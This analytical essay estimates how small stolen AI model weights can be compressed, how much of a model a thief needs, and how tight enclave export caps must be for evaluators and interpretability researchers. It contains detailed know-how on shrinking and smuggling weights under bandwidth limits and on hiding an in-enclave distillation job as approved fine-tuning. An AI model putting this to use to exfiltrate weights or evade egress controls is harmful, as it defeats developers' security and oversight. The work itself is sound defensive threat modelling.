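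Other developers train ternary models from the start. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) examined 29 ternary models, including BitNet, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the BitCPM-CANN series, with up to 8 billion parameters. These are small compared with frontier models. If a leading developer adopted the format to save money on chips, its weights would take up less than 2 bits per parameter even before a thief compressed them.

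### Removing weights, neurons and experts

Pruning deletes parts of a model. The smallest part is a single weight, which the compressor sets to zero and leaves out of the file. The file must then record which weights are missing, and a simple map does this with one bit per original weight. Deleting half of a model's 16-bit weights therefore leaves an average of 9 bits per original weight, 8 for the values and 1 for the map.

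Frantar and Alistarh showed in *SparseGPT* (2023) that models with about 175 billion parameters can lose up to 60% of their weights without retraining and still predict text almost as well. In *QMoE* (2023), they instead used ternary rounding, which turned most of the weights into zeros, and stored the result in a compact code. This shrank a 1.6-trillion-parameter Google model to less than 160 gigabytes, or 0.8 bits per parameter, with a minor loss of accuracy. But that model dated from 2021 and spread its parameters over 2,048 separate blocks in each expert layer. Current models get far more training for their size, so they probably can't be compressed as far without losing more accuracy.

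Deleting whole neurons avoids the need for a map of which weights were removed. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 neurons and 1,000 outputs has 8 million weights. Removing 1,000 of the neurons removes 2 million weights and leaves an ordinary, smaller layer. But every neuron has some useful weights, and deleting it removes those along with the useless ones.

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Compression can delete or merge whole experts. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* describes a version of an earlier Moonshot model in which merging a quarter of the experts cut the file from about 555 to 422 gigabytes. The page recommends the full model for anyone with large enough hardware.

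*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting half the experts in two large models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, caused almost no loss in their ability to write code and call tools. The experts kept were the ones most useful for those tasks, so the smaller copy may be poor at other kinds of work.

### Splitting a matrix into two thin ones

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. A matrix with d rows and d columns has d² numbers. Low-rank approximation replaces it with the product of two thin matrices, one of size d by r and the other r by d, which together have 2dr numbers. If d is 8,192 and r is 1,024, the original matrix has 67 million numbers and the two thin ones have 17 million, a quarter as many. The saving disappears when r reaches d ÷ 2.

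The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation, finds the pair of thin matrices that best approximates the original matrix for any rank r. It works well when a few patterns account for most of the matrix. Many adapters are already pairs of thin matrices, which is one reason they are so small. The full weights of a language model are much less regular, so reducing r soon harms the model's performance.

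*SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adjusted low-rank approximation to reduce the error in the model's outputs rather than in its weights. Shrinking LLaMA-7B by 20% this way still raised its perplexity from 5.7 to 7.9 before any retraining. Ding and colleagues shrank its successor, Llama 2 7B, by about 80% by quantizing it to 3.29 bits per weight, and perplexity rose only from 5.2 to 5.4. The two experiments differ in details, but the gap is so wide that a thief would have little reason to choose low-rank approximation over quantization.

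### Whether the savings multiply

Quantizing from 16 to 4 bits shrinks a model to 0.25 of its size, lossless coding to 0.68, pruning half the weights to 0.5, and merging a quarter of the experts to 0.76. Each step seems fairly harmless by itself, but if the savings multiplied, the model would shrink to 0.065 of its original size, or about 1 bit per parameter.

The savings from lossless coding and quantization overlap almost completely. Lossless coding saves a third of a 16-bit file because the exponents contain little information, and a good 4-bit format has already removed that waste. Measurements on ternary models show how little is left. Georganas and colleagues found that up to 51.5% of the weights in these models were zeros, and designed a format to exploit this. It uses one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and, if it isn't, another for the sign. The best result was 1.485 bits per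 weight instead of 1.625, a saving of 9%. For three of the 29 models, including PrismML's 27-billion-parameter one, the new format took more space than the old one.

Pruning individual weights also saves proportionally less when each weight is stored in fewer bits, because the map of which weights remain still takes one bit per original weight. Deleting half the weights shrinks a 16-bit model to 9 bits per original weight, a ratio of 0.56, and a 4-bit model to 3 bits, a ratio of 0.75. A binary model would grow from 1 bit to 1.5. A more compact map is possible when nearly all the weights are zero, as in *QMoE*, but when half are zero the map still needs at least one bit per weight.

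The file-size reduction from merging or deleting experts multiplies with the reduction from quantization. For example, the Kimi model shrank from 555 to 422 gigabytes with 4-bit weights in both versions. But the errors also accumulate, because each method relies on redundancy in the model, and a model that has lost a quarter of its experts has less left to absorb rounding errors. A developer should allow for the methods being combined, but should not treat the product of the best ratios from each paper as the payload size.

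### Compression aimed at theft

Brown and colleagues asked how small a model can get if the thief retrains it after the theft. They tested two open models from Alibaba on MMLU, an older version of the knowledge test mentioned above, on which random guessing scores about 25. They also measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Prediction loss on web text (lower is better) |
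|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The result that should worry developers is that the smaller model, compressed to 1.15 bits, lost only 1.6 points after retraining on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

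The web-text column is worse for the thief. The rise from 3.28 to 3.69 means the model's perplexity went up by half, so compression removed something that MMLU did not measure. The experience with Qwen3.6-27B suggests this could be the ability to reason through long problems, but Brown and colleagues did not test that.

The larger model did much worse, losing 9 points at 2.26 bits and about half of its advantage over guessing at 1.5 bits. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so the comparison suggests that retraining matters a great deal but doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the copies scored within a point of those from AQLM, an existing codebook method.

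Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 70B might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original. They base this on a low average error between the original and compressed weights. They did not run full evaluations of the Llama 3 models, so their work doesn't show whether the 0.1-bit copy could still write a coherent sentence.

The chart is very weak evidence that a copy with 0.1 bits per weight would be useful. If the weights behave like independent draws from a bell curve, then by the bound that Balın uses, such a copy must have a squared error of at least 4^(−0.1), or 87%, of their variance. Setting every weight to zero gives an error of 100%. The error could look low on a chart simply because the weights are small numbers. A large error doesn't prove that a copy is useless, though, since retraining can find other weights that work, as PrismML's binary model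 shows.

Brown and colleagues assume half a bit per parameter when they estimate how long theft would take. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the closest level at which they tested ability, the small model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

The paper also tests defenses for developers. Training a model to resist compression made its files only 3% to 10% harder to shrink. Another defense, which the paper credits to Shlegeris (2023), is to regularly change the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same. An attacker could easily undo the change in a single layer, but recovering a whole model that way was much harder. The most promising defense, according to the paper, was hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a copy was made. The marks survived further training, but nobody tried to remove them on purpose, and they help only after the weights have been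 stolen.

### Is there a floor?

If a model has learned a certain number of bits of information, no file with fewer bits can reproduce all of it. Two groups have measured how much information a model can hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies they had invented, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across a wide range of model sizes. With 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount of knowledge stored.

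Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise it. The amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.5 to 3.8. This fits well with the compression results, in which models lost almost no performance at 4 bits per weight but a good deal at 2.

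At these rates, a model with 2 trillion parameters could hold between 4 and 7.2 trillion bits, or 500 to 900 gigabytes. If it were full at 2 bits per parameter, then however good the compression method, a copy at 1 bit per parameter would lose at least half of the information it stored, and a copy at 0.1 bits would lose at least 95%.

This floor applies to a full model with perfect recall, and a thief may not need the model to be full or its recall to be perfect. It is not known how full commercial models are. Li's estimates of model size depend on larger models recalling more obscure facts, so real models do use their extra capacity, but they see most facts far fewer than 1,000 times. Much of what they store, such as the exact wording of old web pages, may also be worthless to the thief.

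A thief doesn't have to take public knowledge from the enclave either. The compressed copy can lose that knowledge, and the thief can restore it by retraining on public text, though this takes more computing power. Only what the thief cannot get elsewhere has to pass through the export limit, and for a leading model that is probably its skill at reasoning and at long tasks. Both capacity measurements concern memorised data, so they don't show how many bits a skill takes. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4 suggests that this number can fall quickly as training methods improve.

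### Choosing a payload size

The evidence suggests that compressing a large model to about 2 bits per parameter keeps most of its ability, and that compressing it to about 1 bit keeps enough to make it worth stealing. Larger models seem to lose less ability when compressed, and the methods are still improving, so a developer setting a cap should assume 1 bit per parameter or slightly less. The developer could also measure the figure for its own model by compressing the weights with the best public methods and running its full set of tests on the result, including long reasoning and coding tasks.

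At 1 bit per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 250 gigabytes, a quarter of the payload in the earlier worked example. The caps shrink in proportion. Limiting the loss to 10% in 30 days requires a cap of 0.83 gigabytes a day instead of 3.3, and making the full theft take two years requires a cap of 0.34 instead of 1.4. An ordinary research team's 0.7 gigabytes a day exceeds the two-year cap.

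The last two columns below show how long a thief would take to export the model if they could use the full 1 gigabyte a day, and the closest evidence on the quality of such a copy.

| Bits per parameter | Payload for 2 trillion parameters | Compression ratio | Days at 1 GB a day | Closest evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 TB | 1 | 4,000 | The uncompressed model |
| 4 | 1 TB | 0.25 | 1,000 | Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, at about this size |
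| 2 | 500 GB | 0.125 | 500 | A 35-billion-parameter model fell from 71.3 to 68.2 at 2.29 bits (Ding and colleagues) |
| 1 | 250 GB | 0.063 | 250 | A 27-billion-parameter model kept 89.5% of its average score at 1.125 bits (prism-ml) |
| 0.1 | 25 GB | 0.006 | 25 | Weight error only, with no test of ability (Brown and colleagues) |

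## Whether part of a model is worth taking

The theft times so far are calculated for a thief who needs the whole model. If half were enough, they would all halve. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, but did not test this.

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs close to the leading closed models, so a partial copy of a closed model is worth stealing only if it can still do something that Kimi can't.

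### An arbitrary part

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. A theft stopped three-quarters of the way through might leave the thief with three-quarters of the layers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from small open models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining the pruned model on practice problems from the same set, with solutions from the intact model, brought the score back to 51.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%, while Mistral 7B started at 46.1% and recovered only to 11.3%.

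More training doesn't necessarily close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public model that NVIDIA made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the baseline.

Much of this damage doesn't show up on multiple-choice tests, where the retrained Llama model kept about 90% of its original score. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) notes that a model can lose 20% to 30% of its layers with little effect on simple measures, but reports that removing two or three from a 7-billion-parameter model wiped out the benefit of letting it reason for longer. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a single critical layer cut mathematics scores by 60% to 80%, while recall of facts fell by 10% to 30% at most. Since these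 models have about 30 layers, a thief with 97% of the weights could be missing most of the mathematical ability. The thief could try to retrain the missing layer, which is presumably much easier than replacing eight.

A thief might instead have a tenth of the weights from every layer. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) tested keeping only a tenth chosen for its importance, which would probably work better than a random tenth. When only the largest tenth of the weights remained in OPT-125M, a very small model from Meta, perplexity rose from 27.6 to more than 6,500. The best method, which included retraining, brought it down to 80.

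A chosen tenth is not even very small, because the file has to record which weights it contains. That takes at least

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

per original weight. Storing the surviving weights at 4 bits each adds another 0.4, for a total of 0.87. PrismML's binary model is only slightly larger than that and still works well, so a thief would do much better to take the whole model at low precision.

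Weights that don't work by themselves might still give a thief a head start in training a new model. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights and trained the rest on 50 billion more. They compared it with a model of the same reduced size that started from random weights and was trained only on those 50 billion tokens. With the best choice of individual weights to remove, the cut-down model averaged 68.1% on eight tests, against 61.6% for the model that started from random weights. The lead was smaller when they removed whole layers, 64.4% against 60.7%, and it nearly vanished when they removed 81% of the model.

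According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage initialized part of a 250-billion-parameter model with 5.7 billion parameters copied from its predecessor. At 16 bits each, the copied parameters would fill only 11 gigabytes. In a trial on a slightly smaller version, the model reached a given training loss after 12.6 billion tokens with the copied parameters, compared with 21.5 billion without them. That reduction of about 9 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the 12 trillion on which Upstage trained the final model, although the gap was still widening at that point in the trial, so the eventual reduction may have been larger. A thief could get a similar head start from a public model.

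### A part chosen for one subject

A thief who can choose which part to take does much better, especially if the model is a mixture of experts. In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) removed experts from DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. For each subject, they used 25 sample problems to find the experts that mattered most, and they did no retraining. The table gives average scores on eight tests covering mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and agent tasks.

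| Experts kept in each layer | Chosen for the subject | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (all) | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| 128 | 66.6 | 17.4 |
| 64 | 45.2 | 3.3 |

The right half of the model is therefore nearly as good as the whole in one subject. A quarter is enough for some subjects but not others. With 64 experts, the score on the 2024 AIME problems fell only from 77.1 to 72.8, but the score on medical licensing questions fell from 92.7 to 26.6. The full model is about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so the quarter that can still do competition mathematics would be roughly 190 gigabytes.

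These copies perform poorly on other subjects. The half chosen for mathematics scored 46.1 on coding, compared with 63.3 for the full model, and 3.5 on agent tasks, compared with 40.5. A single half chosen for all the subjects together averaged 61.5.

Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, also kept its coding ability when Lasby and colleagues removed half its experts. But its score for using tools fell from 66.6 to 56.4, and its multiple-choice average from 78.0 to 64.3. When they chose which experts to remove using general web text instead of programming examples, coding ability collapsed, in some models to zero.

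The smallest useful copy of a model may not consist of whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that the neurons most active in a given subject are spread across experts that also serve other subjects. When they selected neurons instead of whole experts and kept three-quarters of the neurons, six models retained 91% to 98% of their average performance. They were trying to preserve performance in several subjects at once, so a copy for one subject could probably be smaller.

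A copy that only has to do one task can be smaller still. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) cut Qwen3-32B in stages to 16% of its parameters, retraining it on the original model's answers. The smaller model still sorted financial headlines into 35 categories reasonably well, but its general knowledge had collapsed long before it was that small.

Removing experts also combines well with low precision, at least for coding. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from a copy of Kimi K2 that already used 4-bit weights, so its coding ability survived at about 2 bits per original parameter. Keeping a quarter of the experts at 2 bits per weight would take about 0.5 bits per original parameter, but the model would lose more ability. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, that is 125 gigabytes, half the size of the whole model at 1 bit per parameter.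 A developer who mainly wants to protect one dangerous skill should therefore plan for a smaller payload than a developer protecting a general-purpose product, and should test cut-down copies on that skill.

### An imitation trained inside the enclave

A thief could also train the smaller imitation that Greenblatt considered, instead of taking the original weights. This is distillation again, but the imitation would learn more from each token than one trained on a customer's data. A customer sees only the model's output text, while a program running beside the weights can read the probability the model assigned to every possible next token.

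The attacker then needs to take only the imitation, whatever the size of the original. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter imitation takes up 15 gigabytes. It could leave in 15 days at 1 gigabyte a day, compared with 1,000 days for the 2-trillion-parameter original.

It is much less clear how good such an imitation would be. NVIDIA used pruning and distillation to turn a 12-billion-parameter model into one with 9 billion. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the result matches or beats Qwen3-8B, a public model of similar size. But that removed only a quarter of the parameters, and the imitation in this example would have to be nearly seventy times smaller than the original. To be worth stealing, it would also have to be better than the best public model of its size.

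A broad imitation needs a lot of computing. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 8B took 194 billion tokens of training and between 2.3 and 7.5 days on a large cluster. A bigger original costs more, because it has to process every token that the imitation learns from. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two for each parameter it uses. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time. Training a 30-billion-parameter imitation of it on 194 billion tokens would take

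(6 × 30 billion + 2 × 32 billion) × 194 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10²² operations

At 400 trillion operations a second, one processor would need about 1,400 days, and a hundred would need two weeks.

Running a hundred processors for two weeks would show up in the job schedule, electricity use and other researchers' waiting times, though a visitor might still pass the job off as approved fine-tuning. The same records would help with the related worry, raised in the Redwood Research post, that intruders might run the model inside the data center for their own purposes.

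A narrow imitation of the model is far easier to hide. Ghita and colleagues used about 2.6 billion training tokens, and their smallest model had about 5 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, a single processor would take about a week to make one pass through that data, and the resulting model would take up 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An operator would be unlikely to notice the computing or the export. But a thief could probably train a model to sort headlines just as well on answers bought through the customer interface. The danger is greater when the developer's filters keep a narrow skill from customers but the model inside the enclave runs without those filters.

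### The difference from a public model

The 100-megabyte adapter was an easy target because one small file held all the changes to a public model. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the list of differences is as long as the model, but most of the differences are tiny and may compress very well.

*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) compressed the differences between Meta's Llama 2 models and versions fine-tuned for chat, mathematics or coding. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the differences shrank 80-fold and the average score was 45.6, compared with 45.4 before compression. For the 13-billion-parameter models, they shrank 133-fold, from 26 gigabytes to about 0.2, again without lowering the average score. A thief limited to 1 gigabyte a day could export these compressed differences in under five hours.

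Those models had received fairly light fine-tuning. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed that more fine-tuning makes the differences from the original weights harder to compress. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and found that the average change to a weight was four times as large after 14 million examples as after 100,000. On five heavily fine-tuned models, BitDelta, an older method that stores one bit per difference, lost 56% of performance, while the paper's new method lost 6% but shrank the differences only eightfold.

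If the 16-bit differences between a fine-tuned model and its public base shrink eightfold, they take up 2 bits per parameter, about what a thief would need for a reasonably good copy of the whole model without the base. At that rate, the differences for a model with 2 trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes, compared with 30 gigabytes if they shrank 133-fold. A company that has only lightly fine-tuned a public model therefore gets little protection from the model's size, while one that has trained it much further may get almost as much as if the base were secret. The same applies to a new version of a closed model whose previous version has leaked.

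### How quickly the necessary size falls

An export budget is a fixed number of bytes, but the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Xiao and colleagues measured this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as its ability per parameter, which they estimate by asking how many parameters a reference model would need to do equally well. As *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts, they fitted the trend to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. If that continues, the size needed for today's ability after t months is

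today's size × 2^(−t ÷ 3.3)

An ability that now takes 1 terabyte would take 80 gigabytes in a year and 6.5 gigabytes in two. A total budget of 50 gigabytes covers 5% of that terabyte today, but after 14 months it would cover all the data needed for the same ability.

The trend does not apply equally to everything a model can do. Li tested 100 open models of different ages and found no significant change over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall. The densing law predicts an improvement about ten times larger than the one he measured. Li's explanation is that better training can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact takes the same number of bits however good the training is. A thief can look up most facts elsewhere, so the part most worth stealing is the reasoning, which can be made smaller.

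Better training methods don't shrink existing weights, and developers have mostly used them to build more capable models, so the largest are still terabytes in size. The budget becomes too loose when a developer replaces the model in the enclave with a smaller one that is just as capable, or when better methods let someone inside the enclave train a smaller imitation of it. By then, public models may have caught up with the old model, giving a thief less reason to take it, but they will not have caught up with a new model that is both smaller and better.

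A developer should therefore recalculate the budget whenever it puts a new model in the enclave, and also at regular intervals, because imitations improve. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found, a budget reviewed every three months would be about twice as large as it should be by the end of each period, and one reviewed every year would be about twelve times as large.

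## How much data evaluation and interpretability research needs to export

A smaller payload calls for a smaller export budget, and at some point, which depends on the kind of research, the budget becomes too small for legitimate work. Evaluators measure what a model does, so their results are mostly scores and text. Interpretability researchers study how a model works, and their recordings of its internal activity can take up more space than the model. The sizes below are for uncompressed data.

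### Scores, transcripts and logs

An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. In the simplest case, only the scores need to leave the environment. For other people to judge whether the scores are fair, they also need transcripts, which record everything the model read and wrote.

| What the evaluator exports | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong on each of 1,400 questions | 1,400 × 1 byte | 1.4 KB |
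| Scores for 50 versions of a model on 100 tests | 50 × 100 × 8 bytes | 40 KB |
| One agent run of 50,000 tokens | 50,000 × 2 bytes | 100 KB |
| A written report with 50 charts | 50 × 100 KB | 5 MB |
| 10,000 agent runs | 10,000 × 100 KB | 1 GB |
| The 20 likeliest tokens at every step of those runs | 500 million × 20 × 8 bytes | 80 GB |
| The probability of every possible token at every step | 500 million × 150,000 × 2 bytes | 150 TB |

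Two bytes is roughly enough to store a token's number in the model's vocabulary, but readable text takes more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical answer to an AIME problem at 1,083 tokens and about 18,000 bits, or 2.1 bytes per token. An English token takes about four bytes as text, and a log also contains timestamps, labels and settings, so a real set of 10,000 runs would more likely fill 2 to 5 gigabytes than 1.

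The format of the log can matter more than the number of runs. Because an agent resends its whole history at every step, a simple logging program that saves each request in full stores the same text many times. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript has 50,000 tokens, but the saved requests contain

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

That is about 25 times as much, so 1 gigabyte of transcripts becomes 25 gigabytes of logs with no new information in them.

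The last two rows of the table cover evaluations that record the model's confidence as well as its text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, saving the probability of every token at every position in the output would take far more space than the weights. An evaluator usually needs only a few of these probabilities, such as that of the correct answer to each question, and can extract them inside the enclave.

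Studies that fine-tune the model also need to export little data. A record of 20 measurements at each of 10,000 training steps takes 800 kilobytes at 4 bytes per measurement. The fine-tuned model is as large as the original and has to stay inside for the same reason.

### Activations and the tools built from them

As a model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These numbers are the model's activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. Interpretability researchers record activations and use them to make several kinds of tools:

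- A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts something about the text or the model, such as whether a statement is false.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features", chosen from a very large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea.
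- An attribution graph is a map of the features that influenced one another on the way to a particular answer.

The next table assumes a model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384, the same width as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each number takes 2 bytes unless the arithmetic shows a different size.

| What the researcher exports | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A steering vector, or a probe for one layer | 16,384 × 2 bytes | 33 KB |
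| An attribution graph with 100,000 links | 100,000 × 12 bytes | 1.2 MB |
| A probe for every layer | 100 × 33 KB | 3.3 MB |
| Activations for one token, all layers | 16,384 × 100 × 2 bytes | 3.3 MB |
| Twenty 50-token examples of each of a million features | 1 million × 20 × 50 × 2 bytes | 2 GB |
| Activations for a million tokens, one layer | 1 million × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 33 GB |
| An autoencoder with a million features, one layer | 2 × 1 million × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 66 GB |
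| Activations for a million tokens, all layers | 1 million × 3.3 MB | 3.3 TB |
| An autoencoder of that size for every layer | 100 × 66 GB | 6.6 TB |

The activations for a single token take up as much space as the transcripts of 33 agent runs. A million tokens is a small sample, equal to 20 runs, but recording all of its activations would produce a file nearly as large as a 4-terabyte model.

The autoencoder is large because it stores two lists of 16,384 numbers for every feature, one for detecting the feature and one for writing it back into the activations. Some attribution graphs depend on a bigger relative, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. With a million features spread evenly over 100 layers, each feature needs one list for reading and an average of 50.5 for writing. The whole transcoder would fill

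1 million × 51.5 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.7 TB

The graph that a researcher draws with it would still take only a megabyte or so.

### How much Gemma Scope stored

These figures are for an imagined model, but work on smaller models follows the same pattern. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on three of its open Gemma 2 models and then published. Before training the autoencoders, the researchers ran the models on billions of tokens of text and saved activations from up to three points in each layer to disk.

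The Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters has a width of 3,584, and the researchers stored each number in 4 bytes. Recording 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer therefore took

8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 TB

which agrees with the figure of about 100 tebibytes that Lieberum and colleagues give (a tebibyte is about 10% more than a terabyte). The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, or 22,500 terabytes. All three models together would fill about 78 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the recordings took up nearly 300,000 times as much space as the weights.

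The researchers saved the activations instead of recording them again for each autoencoder, because keeping the files for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as reproducing them. Saved files also let them retrain with different settings. One training job on the 9-billion-parameter model had to read more than a gigabyte per second from disk to avoid waiting for data. An enclave capped at 1 gigabyte a day would export less in a day than that job reads in a second, so training such an autoencoder outside the enclave would be impractical.

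The finished autoencoders are much smaller than the recordings but still large. Lieberum and colleagues report autoencoders totaling hundreds of billions of parameters. At 4 bytes each, even 200 billion parameters would fill 0.8 terabytes, ten times the size of the Gemma models. A single autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter model, with about a million features, has 7.5 billion parameters.

The measurements of how well the autoencoders worked take up far less space. The researchers ran the autoencoders on about 2.1 million tokens and reported three main quantities: how many features were active at a time, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, and how much using the rebuilt activations worsened the model's predictions. Three numbers for each of 2,000 autoencoders take 24 kilobytes.

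Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a broader successor project, which includes cross-layer transcoders and autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to the one with 27 billion parameters. That largest model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so recording it with the first project's usual settings (8 billion tokens, three points per layer and 4 bytes per number) would have produced about 32,000 terabytes. The actual figure could be quite different.

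Some studies need smaller recordings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model over 50 million tokens. The model has a width of 2,304, so at 2 bytes per number those activations would fill 230 gigabytes. The paper then tested the features on 113 classification tasks, using at most five features for each. The feature indices and weights for all 113 classifiers would fit in about 5 kilobytes.

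Checking an existing autoencoder takes less data than training a new one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 50,000 lists of activations to set up each test and up to 100,000 more to run it. At 2 bytes per number, 150,000 lists take about 0.7 gigabytes for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 4.9 gigabytes for a model with a width of 16,384. A researcher could export a sample of that size under a moderate budget, though it would use much of the allowance for a short project.

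### The estimate of 5 gigabytes a week

There is much less evidence on what researchers actually send and receive. The figure of 5 gigabytes a week in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* is a rough estimate, equal to 250 megabytes (125 million tokens at 2 bytes each) for each of about 20 people. The post gives no breakdown by person or task and states that its numbers are not meant to be exact.

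A bigger problem is that the estimate counts all the text that models send back to researchers and their coding agents, rather than only what they would need to export from an enclave. The researchers and agents probably read most of this text once and never need it again. If they worked inside an enclave, nearly all of it would stay there, so 5 gigabytes a week may be far too high for evaluators.

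The estimate could also be far too low. By the same estimate, researchers send the models about 20 times as much text as they receive, or 100 gigabytes a week. Some of that text is files and results for coding agents, which would count as egress if the agents ran outside the enclave. The estimate also leaves out activations, so it can't be used to set a limit for interpretability research. Agent use has also grown so quickly since early 2026 that the same 20 people would probably produce a different figure now.

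An enclave's operator could easily get better evidence by recording the size and type of every file that researchers ask to export over a few months, then publishing the totals without revealing the files' contents.

### What outside evaluators take away now

Several outside groups now evaluate models inside AI companies. As in an enclave, the evaluators work on the company's systems and take away mainly a report.

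In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people use equipment and offices that Anthropic provides, and have access to internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

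METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. A limit on bytes would not have protected those details, since a few sentences can reveal a training method.

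OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, whose tasks differ enough to need quite different data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors may get model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

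| Organisation | Work at OpenAI | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Analyses model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its assessments |
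| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Goodfire's task is the most likely to produce huge recordings. But Goodfire will analyse the model with its own software while embedded at OpenAI, where the main users of its findings also work, so it should have little need to export activations.

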